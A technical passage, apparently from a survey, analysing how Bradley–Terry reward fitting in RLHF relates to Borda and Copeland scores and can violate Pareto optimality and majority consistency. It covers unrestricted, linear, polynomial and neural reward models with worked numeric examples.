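Blue beats each of the others by three votes to two, and red beats green by five to none, so the majority ranking is blue, red, green. Across all pairs, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2. The fitted rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. Three of the five voters put blue first, yet red gets the highest reward, so the method also violates majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

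The predicted shares show where the error comes from:

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between red and green must equal the gap between red and blue plus the gap between blue and green. The 5–0 vote favours a wide gap between red and green. The fit widens it by raising red above blue and pushing green further below blue, so it predicts the wrong winner between red and blue. Each prediction is off by about 17.6 percentage points. With three candidates, the errors are equal in size because each candidate is in two pairs and its two errors must cancel.

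If nobody had compared green with anything, blue's reward would have been higher than red's by ln(3/2), or 0.41. Adding the comparisons with green makes red's reward higher by 0.31, although no voter has changed their mind about red and blue. Suppose a policy starts out giving red and blue equally often, and we count only the times it gives one of the two. At β = 5, it would give blue 88% of the time after training on the rewards fitted without green, but red 82% of the time after training on those fitted with green.

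Maura-Rivero and colleagues find the choice of red counterintuitive and want the model to return blue. Red can be defended as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual reply, that Borda rewards broad acceptability and so can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

The result also depends on how often green appears, which is harder to defend from either side. In the general version of the theorem, the Borda score measures how a candidate does against an opponent drawn from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. If the developer draws both colours in each comparison independently from the same distribution, red finishes above blue only when green makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Below that, blue wins with the same five voters. In RLHF, a language model usually generates the responses that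 annotators compare, so how often it produces a particular bad answer can decide which of two better answers gets the higher reward.

Cycles cause a different problem. If three people rank the colours red > blue > green, green > red > blue, and blue > green > red, every colour wins three pairwise votes and all the fitted rewards are equal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect random variation in training to give one colour a slightly higher reward in practice, and a strongly optimised policy would then favour that colour without any basis in the votes.

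### Other models of noisy choice

The Bradley–Terry model is a random utility model. In such models, each candidate x has a true utility r(x), which a person perceives with random noise. The person picks whichever candidate seems better, so the probability of preferring a to b is F(r(a) − r(b)), where the shape of F depends on the noise. F is σ in the Bradley–Terry model, while the Thurstone–Mosteller model uses normally distributed noise.

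*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) proves that, across this family, maximum likelihood on everyone's pooled comparisons satisfies a version of Pareto optimality and a monotonicity axiom but fails PMC and separability. These results hold under mild conditions on F, which both the Bradley–Terry and the Thurstone–Mosteller models meet. One of the paper's motivating cases was a study that asked online workers which of two kidney patients should receive a transplant, then fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to all the answers.

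Noothigattu and colleagues had to define Pareto optimality carefully because pooled data may not include every voter's view of every pair. Suppose a beat b 100 times, b beat c once and c beat a once, with no other comparisons. Each pair is unanimous, so a rule that followed every unanimous pair would have to rank a above b, b above c and c above a, which is impossible. Bradley–Terry fitting instead places a about 4.7 above b and c halfway between them, which seems sensible given how little evidence there is on c. They therefore apply the axiom only if a beat b more often than it lost to b, and also won more and lost less than b against every other candidate. In that case, a's fitted reward cannot be below b's, because swapping the two rewards would then make the observed choices more probable.

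Monotonicity requires that if the developer adds comparisons in which a beat b, a's reward does not fall relative to any other candidate's, and b's does not rise relative to any other's. Noothigattu and colleagues consider monotonicity their main result. It means that an annotator can never lower a response's score relative to the others by voting for it.

To see how often PMC fails, they sampled three-candidate datasets in which the majorities agree with a ranking a, b, c, drawing each of the three majority shares at random between 50% and 100%. Bradley–Terry fitting returned a different ranking in 16.6% of them, and Thurstone–Mosteller in 17.8%. The Borda theorem explains the first figure. Let m(a, b) be the amount by which a's share against b exceeds one half. The fitted reward of b is higher than that of a when

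m(b, c) > 2 m(a, b) + m(a, c),

and c finishes above b when m(a, b) > 2 m(b, c) + m(a, c). Under this way of drawing datasets, each event has probability 1/12, and the two cannot happen together, so the exact failure rate is one sixth. In the colour example, red's margin over green is 0.5, more than 2 × 0.1 + 0.1. Real annotators' majorities are not spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so one sixth is not an estimate for real data. The inequality is more useful, since it shows that failures need one lopsided pair alongside close ones.

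### Unequal numbers of comparisons

In Noothigattu and colleagues' counterexample for PMC, a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is a, b, c, but the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards are 0.32 for b, 0 for a and −1.26 for c. If every pair were compared equally often with the same win percentages, b would still come first, because it would win an average of 65% of its votes and a would win 60%. Noothigattu and colleagues also count this normalised example as a failure, although Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the counterexample relies on comparing some pairs more often than others.

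When comparison counts are unequal, each candidate's predicted number of wins at the optimum still equals its actual number, but each candidate faces its own mix of opponents. The function f therefore differs between candidates, and the fitted ranking no longer has to follow the Borda score.

Suppose a developer collects 20 comparisons of each pair, and a beats b by 12 to 8, a beats c by 12 to 8, and b beats c by 15 to 5. Candidate a has 24 wins and b has 23, so the fitted ranking is a, b, c, which agrees with the majority on every pair. The developer then collects another 180 comparisons of b with c, which split in the same proportion, for a total of 150 to 50. The fitted reward for b is now about 0.08 higher than a's, even though no win percentage has changed and none of the new comparisons involved a. At this 3-to-1 split, b overtakes a once the developer has more than 40 comparisons of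 b with c.

Unequal counts matter most for separability, which Noothigattu and colleagues apply to each pair: if a gets a higher reward than b in each of two datasets, it must also get a higher reward in the combined dataset. In one dataset of their counterexample, a beats c by 6 to 4 and c beats b by 100 to 1. In the other, a again beats c by 6 to 4, and b beats a by 100 to 1. Each dataset alone puts a above c. In the combined dataset, the overwhelming evidence for c over b and for b over a outweighs the 12 to 8 vote for a over c, so c gets a higher reward than a. That seems a reasonable response to the combined evidence.

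If a developer compares every pair equally often within each dataset, Bradley–Terry fitting cannot violate separability. It ranks candidates by their number of wins, and a candidate with more wins than another in both datasets also has more in total. Thurstone–Mosteller fitting does not always rank by wins, and Noothigattu and colleagues found that it violates separability on about 1.5% of pairs of such datasets with three candidates.

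### When the optimum is finite

The Borda proof sets the slopes of the loss to zero, so it needs a reward function that minimizes the loss. Sometimes none exists. If every voter ranks green last, for example, lowering green's reward always reduces the loss.

Noothigattu and colleagues give the exact condition for a finite optimum. An arrow runs from a to b if at least one voter prefers a to b. For data that link all the candidates together, a finite optimum exists exactly when one can follow arrows from any candidate to any other. Equivalently, no finite optimum exists exactly when the candidates can be divided into two groups such that nobody preferred a member of the second group to a member of the first. A unanimous vote on one pair does not by itself rule out a finite optimum. In the colour example, nobody prefers green to red, but two people prefer green to blue and three prefer blue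 to red, so the arrows lead from green to red through blue.

If the data fall into separate groups with no comparisons between them, each group must pass this test on its own. The rewards are then not unique, because adding a constant to every reward in one group leaves the loss unchanged.

A small penalty removes the difficulty. Add λ/2 times the sum of squared rewards to the loss, where λ is any positive number. A finite optimum then always exists and is unique, and the condition from the proof becomes

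f(r(a)) + λ r(a) = 1/2 + sum over b of w(a, b).

The left side still rises with r(a), so the fitted rewards still rank the candidates by Borda score. The penalty changes only the gaps between the rewards.

### Fitting to majority labels

Fitting to the majority's choice on each pair, instead of to the individual votes, is common but changes the voting rule. Each share w(a, b) becomes 1 if a majority prefers a and 0 if a majority prefers b, so a candidate's total is the number of opponents it beats, called its Copeland score. By the same proof, the fitted rewards now rank the candidates by this score.

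Xiao and colleagues prove this and conclude that the modified method, which they call Copeland RLHF, satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and Condorcet consistency when voters rank all the candidates. Their proof for PO shows only that a unanimously preferred candidate never ranks below the other, which would permit a tie. In fact, it always ranks strictly higher. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and every opponent that b beats, so a has at least one more win. These guarantees assume that every response has its own reward, and not all of them hold with a linear reward function.

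The proof by Xiao and colleagues also assumes a finite optimum, but in exactly the cases that PMC covers, majority labels give no finite optimum. If the majorities agree with a ranking, the top candidate never loses, so its reward grows without limit. A penalty repairs the argument, but its weight λ then determines the gaps between rewards. In the colour example with majority labels, counting each pair once in the loss, the gap between blue and red is about 1.8 for λ = 0.1 and about 3.4 for λ = 0.01. For each λ, the gap between red and green is the same as that between blue and red, although one vote was 5–0 and the other was 3–2.

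Following the majority here means discarding the margins. At β = 5, a gap of 1.8 multiplies the odds of blue against red by more than 6,000, so the two voters who prefer red almost never get it. If the developer had fitted only the individual votes on blue and red, the odds would have risen by a factor of less than eight.

Majority labels can also be unreliable when each pair gets only a few votes. If 60% of people prefer blue to red, the majority of three randomly chosen annotators agrees with the population's majority 65% of the time. With five annotators the figure is 68%, and with 25 it is 85%. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs many more labelers and much more data.

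When majorities cycle, fitting to majority labels can lose differences that are present in the individual votes. In the 23-voter example, Copeland ties all three candidates and fitting to majority labels gives them the same reward, whereas fitting to the individual votes puts c first.

### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues also argue that RLHF works well in practice, despite violating so many axioms, because developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair. They assume that exactly one labeler compares any two responses, that different labelers may judge different pairs, and that even one person's choices may be cyclic. Under these assumptions, they prove that Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency. This holds because, with one vote on each pair, the share of labelers who prefer one response to the other is always 0 or 1, so the Borda and Copeland scores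 are the same.

The proof has the same gap as the one for majority labels. A response that wins all its comparisons has no finite optimal reward, so both conclusions concern only datasets without a finite optimum. Again, adding a penalty makes both conclusions correct.

Xiao and colleagues say the same assumption breaks PO. If one labeler prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, the three fitted rewards are equal, even though the only vote on a and b favours a. They do not consider this a serious limitation, and in their appendix they call PO not well defined in this setting. The failure comes from one person making three choices that no ranking could satisfy together, not from how the method combines different people's views.

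A larger problem is that "the majority" on each pair is now one person. When one of InstructGPT's contractors ranked a set of responses, all the comparisons came from that ranking, so they could not form a cycle. The PMC ranking for that set is therefore the contractor's own, and by the theorem, unrestricted fitting reproduces it without combining different people's preferences.

If different people judge different pairs, the labels can easily misrepresent the population. Suppose the five voters in the colour example stand for a whole population, and a developer asks one randomly chosen person about each pair. The labels match the population's majority ranking only if the person asked about blue and red and the person asked about blue and green both prefer blue. Each does so with probability 0.6, so blue comes first 36% of the time. Red comes first 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24%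 the labels form a cycle and all three colours tie. The method satisfies PMC for the labels in every case, even when its ranking differs from the population's majority ranking.

So the theorem does not explain why RLHF works. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels, and advise developers who collect several votes per pair to switch to majority labels. Later authors have repeated the result with fewer qualifications. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarises it as showing that RLHF satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency if a single evaluator labels each comparison, without mentioning that the majority is then just that evaluator's vote.

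## Why Bradley–Terry fitting of linear reward models breaks both axioms

When every response has its own reward, Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies PO. But a real reward model computes each reward from a description of the response, so it can't set the rewards one by one. Ge and colleagues proved that both axioms can fail for the simplest model of this kind, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the response's features. Their proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of other loss functions.

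### The linear social choice model

Each candidate c has a feature vector x_c, a list of d numbers that differs from every other candidate's. A reward function is a list θ of d weights, and the reward of c is

r(c) = θ · x_c = θ₁ × (first feature) + … + θ_d × (last feature).

Candidate a therefore has a higher reward than b exactly when θ · (x_a − x_b) is positive. The weight vectors that meet this condition fill one side of the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to x_a − x_b. Weight vectors on the hyperplane give a and b the same reward.

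Each pair of candidates defines one such hyperplane. These hyperplanes divide the space of weights into regions, and all weight vectors inside one region produce the same ranking. A ranking is feasible if the weight vectors in some region produce it. Multiplying θ by a positive number does not change the ranking, so with two features each region is a wedge with its tip at the origin.

Ge and colleagues use "linear social choice" for the setting where every voter's ranking is feasible and the aggregation rule must also return a feasible ranking.

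The restriction can be severe. For example, a linear reward model whose only feature is response length can produce just two of the six rankings of three responses. Nasipuri and colleagues give the same case, with a feature value of 0 for response a, 1 for b and 2 for c. The reward of b is always the average of the other two, so b can't rank first or last.

Averages also rule out some rankings when there are more features. Suppose the first feature is 1 if an answer contains a worked example and 0 if not, and the second does the same for a summary. Someone who wants an answer to have exactly one of the two would rank (1, 0) and (0, 1) above (0, 0) and (1, 1). No linear reward can produce this ranking, because the rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to θ₁ + θ₂, and so do those of (0, 0) and (1, 1), so neither pair can lie entirely above the other.

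### When every ranking is feasible

Every ranking is feasible exactly when there are at most d + 1 candidates and they are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. The differences between one candidate and each of the others are then linearly independent, so a developer can choose any reward gaps and solve for weights that produce them. With d + 2 or more candidates, some of them always split into two groups with a common weighted average, as in the example with the summary, so no linear reward can rank all of one group above all of the other.

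Thomas Cover worked out in 1967 how many rankings remain. If Q(m, d) is the largest possible number of feasible rankings of m candidates with d features, then

Q(m + 1, d) = Q(m, d) + m × Q(m, d − 1),

starting from Q(m, 1) = 2 for two or more candidates. The formula gives these values:

| Candidates | All rankings | Feasible with 2 features | Feasible with 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
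| 4 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 72 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 72 | 1,094 |

Most rankings are infeasible when candidates greatly outnumber features. Nasipuri and colleagues write that this holds whenever there are more than d + 1 candidates for d features, but with three features and five candidates, 72 of the 120 rankings are still feasible.

The threshold of d + 1 also appears in a related model, in which each voter has a position among the candidates and prefers closer ones. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) gives the same recursion for that model, with different starting values, and finds that all rankings can occur when there are at most d + 1 candidates. With more candidates, the number of possible rankings grows roughly as m^(2d) / (2^d d!), far more slowly than m!. *Permutations of point sets in ℝᵈ* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact maximum,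 which Good and Tideman found in 1977. For nine candidates and two features, it is 583.

These limits can matter for language models, even though their internal representations contain thousands of numbers and an annotator ranks fewer than ten responses to a prompt. Every ranking of the responses to a single prompt is probably feasible, but the same weights have to score the responses to every prompt. If people compare only responses to the same prompt, P prompts with K responses each produce P(K − 1) separate differences. The weights can give every combination of rankings only if those differences are linearly independent, which requires P(K − 1) to be at most d, the number of features. For InstructGPT's training data, with about 33,000 prompts and at least four responses to each, d would have to be at least about 99,000.

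### How close this is to a real reward model

Reward models usually end in a linear layer. If a developer freezes the language model beneath it and trains only that layer, the reward is exactly linear, with the language model's internal representation as the features. Ge and colleagues justify their linear model this way.

A theorem about frozen features applies most directly when a developer fits a new top layer on an existing model. Developers usually train the whole network, which can change the features of two responses to fit the comparisons, so the theorem does not automatically apply. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* treats the choice of features as part of the problem, because two responses with the same features must receive the same reward.

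The assumption about voters is also an idealisation, since people's preferences need not be linear in the features that a language model computes. Hollender and Kraiczy find the assumption more realistic when the voters are a few written principles. They appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that some high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's internal representation. A principle such as "be less toxic" could then be one direction θ, and a response would satisfy it better the further it lay in that direction.

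These assumptions make a negative result stronger, though. The features contain everything the voters care about, every voter ranks every candidate, and some feasible ranking always satisfies PO. If the fitted reward still violates PO, the reason cannot be missing information or an inadequate reward class.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem concerns rules that choose θ by minimizing a loss. For every voter who prefers a to b, the loss includes a penalty ℓ(r(b) − r(a)), where r(b) − r(a) is negative if a has the higher reward. Bradley–Terry fitting uses ℓ(x) = ln(1 + exp(x)).

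The theorem states that a linear rule of this kind fails both PO and PMC if its loss function meets two conditions:

- The lowest value that ℓ approaches is below ℓ(0).
- Either ℓ is convex and never decreases, or ℓ is strictly convex.

With a convex loss, each further step in the wrong direction adds at least as much loss as the one before. The Bradley–Terry loss, the exponential loss exp(x), the hinge loss max(0, 1 + x) and the squared loss (1 + x)² are all convex. The squared loss is strictly convex, but it also penalises the model when the winner's reward exceeds the loser's by more than 1.

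The condition on ℓ(0) excludes losses that are at their lowest when two responses have equal rewards. With max(0, x), for example, setting every weight to zero gives a total loss of zero, so minimizing the loss doesn't determine a ranking. A loss that counts disagreements is not convex, so the theorem does not cover it.

When no finite weight vector minimizes the loss, Ge and colleagues let the rule return any ranking produced by weight vectors whose loss comes arbitrarily close to the infimum. The failures do not depend on how the rule breaks ties.

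The conditions also admit some losses that are smaller when the losing response scores somewhat higher than the winner. Such a loss fails with just two candidates and one voter, because the fit reverses the voter's only preference. For losses that reward agreement, the proof needs six candidates.

### A worked example

This example has three candidates with two features each: a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Each has a near copy: a′ at (1.9, 1), b′ at (0.9, 1) and c′ at (−0.1, 0.05). Two voters weight the features (1, 4), and a third weights them (−1, 0). The table lists each candidate's reward under the voters' own weights and under the fitted weights.

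| Candidate | Features | Two voters, weights (1, 4) | Third voter, weights (−1, 0) | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two voters rank the candidates a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The third ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. All three prefer c′ to c, and they split two to one on every other pair.

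Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over all 15 pairs gives weights of about (0.42, 0.09). The fitted reward of c′ is −0.1 × 0.42 + 0.05 × 0.09, or about −0.04, while c has a reward of 0. The fitted ranking is a, a′, b, b′, c, c′. It puts c above c′ although every voter prefers c′, which violates PO. The majority's ranking is feasible, since the weights (1, 4) produce it, but the fitted ranking differs from it, which violates PMC.

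The reason becomes clearer if each copy moves towards its original until the two coincide. Only a, b and c then matter. Two voters in three prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, so the best fit puts b exactly halfway between a and c. Moving from b to a raises only the first feature, by 1. Moving from c to b raises both features by 1. If the two steps are worth the same, the second feature must be worth nothing. The fitted weights are therefore (g, 0), where g solves

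σ(g) + σ(2g) = 4/3,

which gives g of about 0.468. The model predicts that a beats b 61% of the time and that a beats c 72% of the time, against an actual share of 67% for both.

So the fitted reward rises with the first feature and ignores the second. Compared with c, candidate c′ has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. The two majority voters prefer c′ because they care four times as much about the second feature as about the first, and the third voter prefers it because they dislike the first. The fit gives the first feature the majority's sign but loses the majority's strong preference for the second, so it ranks c above c′ even though every voter prefers c′. The voters prefer c′ for different reasons, and Mongin would discount that kind of unanimity, but here no voter is mistaken about any fact.

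With the copies at their positions in the table, the unanimous vote moves the fit a little, from (0.468, 0) to (0.42, 0.09). For c′ to tie with c, the second weight would have to be twice the first. The best weights that satisfy this are about (0.22, 0.44), and their total loss per voter is 9.83, compared with 9.80 for the unrestricted optimum. Relative to that optimum, they reduce the loss by 0.019 on the pair that everyone agrees about and increase it by 0.051 on the 14 disputed pairs.

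The reward gap in this example is only 0.04. At β = 5, training on this reward multiplies the odds of c′ against c by 0.83, which few users would notice. The same construction can produce a much larger gap if there are many slightly different versions of a, b and c, so that comparisons among them greatly outnumber those involving c′. The fitted weights then stay near (0.468, 0) wherever c′ is. If c′ is at (−1, 0.5), all three voters still prefer it to c, but its reward is about 0.47 lower, and training at β = 5 cuts its odds against c to about a tenth of their original value.

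### The general proof and an error in it

Ge and colleagues extend the argument to other losses by replacing the numbers with symbols. A share p of the voters has the majority's ranking and the rest have the other. The copies a′ and b′ are shifted by (−ε, 0) and c′ by (−ε, δε), where ε is small. The worked example has p = 2/3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5.

The proof starts with a, b and c alone. For any loss in the family that rewards agreement, there is a share p between one half and 1 for which every optimal reward function puts a above some positive threshold and b at or below a lower one. Since θ₁ = r(a) − r(b), the first weight is at least the distance between the thresholds. The second weight, θ₂ = 2r(b) − r(a), cannot exceed a fixed bound. A small enough δ therefore makes −θ₁ + δθ₂ negative for all such weights, so a step from c to c′ lowers the reward.

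Next they add the copies at ε = 0, so each copy coincides with its original. Every comparison among a, b and c now appears four times, because each side may be an original or a copy. The three comparisons between a candidate and its own copy each add ℓ(0) to the loss, regardless of the weights. The total loss is therefore four times the original loss plus 3ℓ(0), and the same weights minimise it.

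The last step separates the copies by a small amount ε. The disputed pairs keep the optimal weights within a bounded region, and the loss changes continuously with ε, so a small ε moves the optimal weights only slightly. Ge and colleagues use Berge's maximum theorem to show that the fit still ranks c above c′ for every sufficiently small ε.

The published proof wrongly gives the majority's weights as (1, 1) and lists the reward of c′ as (1 − δ)ε, which is positive. The correct value is −ε + δε, which is negative because the proof requires δ < 1. Voters with weights (1, 1) would therefore rank c above c′, and the unanimous preference would disappear. Nasipuri and colleagues mention an incorrect value of θ in the proof and say that correcting it establishes the result. Weights of (1, t) with t > 1/δ produce the intended ranking. With δ = 0.5, t must be above 2, and the worked example uses 4.

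Another repair for the Bradley–Terry loss keeps the weights (1, 1) and makes δ larger than 1. It works because the fit gives the second feature almost no weight when the copies are close, so a larger shift in that feature barely affects the reward of c′. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses this repair with δ = 2 and ε = 0.01. The repair with (1, t) is more general, because for some other losses the second weight may be positive at an optimum, and a large δ could then raise c′ above c.

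Rawat also simulated the construction, with 60% of voters in the majority group and random errors in their choices. In each of 30 runs, he fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model to between 5 and 2,000 comparisons per pair. The share of runs that violated PO and PMC rose as the data grew, and at 2,000 comparisons per pair every run violated both. Collecting more comparisons of the same pairs would not fix such a violation, because more data only brings the fit closer to the wrong optimum.

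### Why the unanimous preference loses

At the optimum, the weights balance the pulls of all the comparisons. Each pair pulls θ along the line between its two candidates' features, with a strength equal to the actual share of votes minus the predicted share. In symbols, the sum over all pairs of

(w(a, b) − σ(r(a) − r(b))) × (x_a − x_b)

is zero. In the worked example, the pair c′ and c has the largest prediction error: the model gives c′ a 49% chance where the voters are unanimous. But the two candidates' features are only 0.11 apart. Those of a and c′ are 2.3 apart, so a given error on that pair pulls 20 times as hard.

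The same condition requires unrestricted fitting to match every candidate's total wins. With linear rewards, the errors in those totals need only cancel after each is multiplied by the candidate's features, which gives one equation per feature instead of one per candidate. Candidate c′ wins 2.33 contests per voter and c wins 1.33, so unrestricted fitting would put c′ well above c. The linear fit predicts 1.79 for c′ and 1.85 for c. It cannot give very different rewards to candidates with nearly identical features, so it roughly matches their combined total, and the pairs in dispute determine which comes out slightly ahead.

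Hollender and Kraiczy isolate the cause in an example with a single voter, and so no disagreement. The voter compares three candidates, x at (1, 0), y at (0, 0) and z close to y. I set z at (−0.1, 0.1) and the voter's weights at (0.5, 1). The voter's rewards are then 0.5 for x, 0.05 for z and 0 for y, so the ranking is x, z, y. If the fitted weight vector must have length 1, the Bradley–Terry optimum is about (0.998, 0.055). This gives z a reward of −0.094 and y a reward of 0, so the fitted model ranks y above z even though the voter prefers z.

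Weights in the voter's own direction, (0.447, 0.894), would rank all three candidates correctly, but their total loss is 1.68, against 1.34 for the fitted weights. Because the length of the weight vector is limited, putting more weight on one feature leaves less for the other. Weight on the first feature widens the gaps between x and the other two candidates, which reduces the loss on two comparisons. Weight on the second feature mainly widens the gap between z and y, which are so close that even putting all the weight there would reduce the loss on that pair only slightly. The total loss is therefore lowest when almost all the weight is on the first feature, even though this ranks z and y in the wrong order.

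This failure disappears without the limit on the weights, because a developer could multiply the voter's weights by 100 and bring the loss close to zero, which no reward function that ranked a pair wrongly could match. Scaling up the weights stops working when voters disagree. If they split two to one on a pair, a gap of g in favour of the majority adds at least g/3 to the average loss per voter, because the dissenting voter's loss grows with the gap. If the feature differences of the disputed pairs span the feature space, enlarging the weights in any direction eventually raises the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy call this effect "an implicit norm constraint." Comparisons that are frequent or have large feature differences then have more influence over how the fit uses the available reward gaps.

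Rescaling the features does not solve the problem when annotator disagreement limits the size of θ. If a feature is multiplied by 10, the fit can divide its weight by 10 and produce exactly the same rewards, so the optimum in the worked example would still put c above c′. Scale does matter when the length of θ is explicitly limited, because a feature with larger values needs less weight. Developers often penalize large weights during training, and such a penalty can cause the single-voter failure even if the annotators never disagree.

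PO also fails only when there are too many candidates for the number of features. With two features, a linear reward can produce any reward gaps among three candidates that do not lie on a line. Linear fitting then gives the same result as unrestricted fitting, and Hollender and Kraiczy note that any finite optimum satisfies PO. The same holds for up to d + 1 candidates in general position with d features, but PO can fail with d + 2. They show that the six candidates can be reduced to four by copying only one point. In the worked example, the fit still ranks c above c′ when a′ and b′ are dropped and c′ is moved to (−0.01, 0.005).

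PMC, by contrast, can fail even when every ranking is feasible. With three candidates in the plane, all six rankings are feasible, but linear fitting still follows the Borda score, so it would again rank red above blue for the five voters who ranked colours.

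## Whether richer reward models or better-chosen comparisons help

A developer who wants to keep fitting rewards by minimising a loss can change the reward class or the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy study both changes, assuming in both cases that voters' preferences are linear in the features. They prove that fitting polynomials or small neural networks can still violate PO. They also prove that fitting a linear reward satisfies PO when the feature differences between compared items have equal length and point evenly in all directions, although it can still violate PMC.

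### Polynomial reward models

With two features x and y, a polynomial of degree 2 can use x², xy and y² as well as x and y, so it can be curved, unlike a linear reward. But for every degree, Hollender and Kraiczy construct a dataset on which the best polynomial of that degree violates both PO and PMC. Their proof covers any loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

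Their example has three voters. Two want as much x as possible and ignore y, and the third wants as much y as possible and ignores x. Except for one pair of near-duplicates, the candidates form a chain in which each has more x and less y than the one before, so the voters split two to one on every other pair. The near-duplicates are c₁ at (0, 0) and c₀ at (δ, δ), where δ is a tiny positive number. All three voters prefer c₀ because it has slightly more of both features.

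To position the other candidates, Hollender and Kraiczy first suppose that c₀ and c₁ coincide and let each position have its own reward. With c₁'s reward set to zero, a unique set of rewards minimizes the loss, and these rewards rise along the chain. They then place each of the other candidates so that −x − y equals its reward. For degree 2 and the Bradley–Terry loss, the positions are approximately as follows.

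| Candidate | Position (x, y) | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| c₂ | (1.27, −1.54) | 0.27 |
| c₃ | (1.44, −1.89) | 0.44 |
| c₄ | (1.62, −2.23) | 0.62 |
| c₅ | (2.79, −3.58) | 0.79 |
| c₆ | (2.97, −3.94) | 0.97 |
| c₇ | (3.15, −4.31) | 1.15 |

No reward function can have a lower loss than the best unrestricted rewards, so −x − y is an optimal quadratic, and it is the only one. Candidates c₂, c₃ and c₄ lie on the line y = 1 − 2x, and c₅, c₆ and c₇ lie on y = 2 − 2x. If another quadratic gave the same rewards, the difference between the two would be zero at three points on each line. A quadratic with three zeros on a line is zero along the whole line, so the difference would be a constant multiple of (y + 2x − 1)(y + 2x − 2). That product equals 2 at the origin, where the difference must also be zero, so the difference is zero everywhere. For degree d, the construction uses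 d lines with d + 1 candidates on each, for d(d + 1) + 2 candidates in total.

The fitted function falls when either feature rises, although no voter wants less of either. It still ranks the chain in the majority's order because y falls faster along the chain than x rises. The majority voters' reward function, x, would rank every candidate as they do, but it puts c₂ 1.27 above c₁ and c₃ 0.17 above c₂. The best-fitting gaps are 0.27 and 0.17, and no rescaling of x can match both.

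If c₀ moves slightly away from c₁, the best polynomial changes continuously, so for small enough δ it stays close to −x − y and gives c₀ a reward about 2δ lower than c₁'s. This violates PO, and it also violates PMC because two of the three voters share a ranking that the polynomial x produces. The reversed gap shrinks with δ, and the theorem gives no minimum size for it.

### Neural networks of a fixed width

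In a neural network reward model with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each unit computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The reward is a weighted sum of these outputs plus another constant. With two features and d units, the reward is a surface made of flat pieces that meet along at most d straight lines.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for every width of at least 2, there is a limit W such that networks of that width can violate Pareto optimality when every parameter is between −W and W. Limiting the parameters guarantees that an optimum exists. The proof also works for any larger limit, though the near-duplicates may then have to be closer together.

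The voters are the same as before, and the aim is again for the best available reward to decrease in both features. This time the reward depends only on x + y and has d sloping strips, each M times as steep as the last. Hollender and Kraiczy put a block of candidates on each strip. The d lines of a competing network divide the plane into at most 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 regions, and each block contains three times that many candidates, so each block has at least three candidates in a single region, where the competitor is linear. No three candidates lie on a line, so a competitor that matches the optimal rewards must also match their slope there. For all but finitely many values of M, a network with d units can reproduce all d slopes only if every unit depends on x + y alone. Any optimal network therefore decreases in both features near the two near-duplicates and ranks them against the unanimous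 vote.

Hollender and Kraiczy state this theorem only for PO, but their example also violates PMC. The majority's ranking is feasible because two units can reproduce the function x, one for its positive values and the other for its negative values.

The failures are conjectured to extend to networks of any fixed depth and width over frozen features, and to transformers of a fixed architecture, but nobody has proved this.

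### A model fixed first, then a dataset built against it

Both theorems fix the model class first and then construct a dataset on which it fails. Neither gives a single dataset on which every model fails, and no dataset makes polynomials of every degree fail. A polynomial of degree 7 can give the eight candidates above any rewards, so fitting it gives the same result as unrestricted fitting, which satisfies PO.

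The constructed datasets are also large relative to the models that fail on them. For a quadratic, which has five adjustable coefficients besides its constant, eight candidates are enough. For a polynomial of degree 10, with 65 such coefficients, the construction needs 112 candidates. For a network of width 10, with 41 parameters, it uses 1,683 candidates, and the voters must judge all of the roughly 1.4 million pairs. Reward models based on large language models usually have far more parameters than training comparisons, so the theorems give little indication of how often such models reverse a unanimous preference in their training data.

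A richer model class removes the conflict that caused the violation, but doesn't guarantee PO on responses that nobody has compared. Suppose the dataset above did not include c₀. Many polynomials of degree 7 give the other seven candidates the rewards that minimize the loss. Some of these polynomials rank c₀ above c₁ and others rank it below, so the ranking depends on the training procedure.

A richer class also does not rescue PMC, because full flexibility only brings the fit back to the Borda ranking.

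### Two sources of loss

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives a way to separate what a larger model can improve from what it cannot. It considers a reward computed in two stages, where a representation turns each response into a list of numbers and a function then turns the list into a reward.

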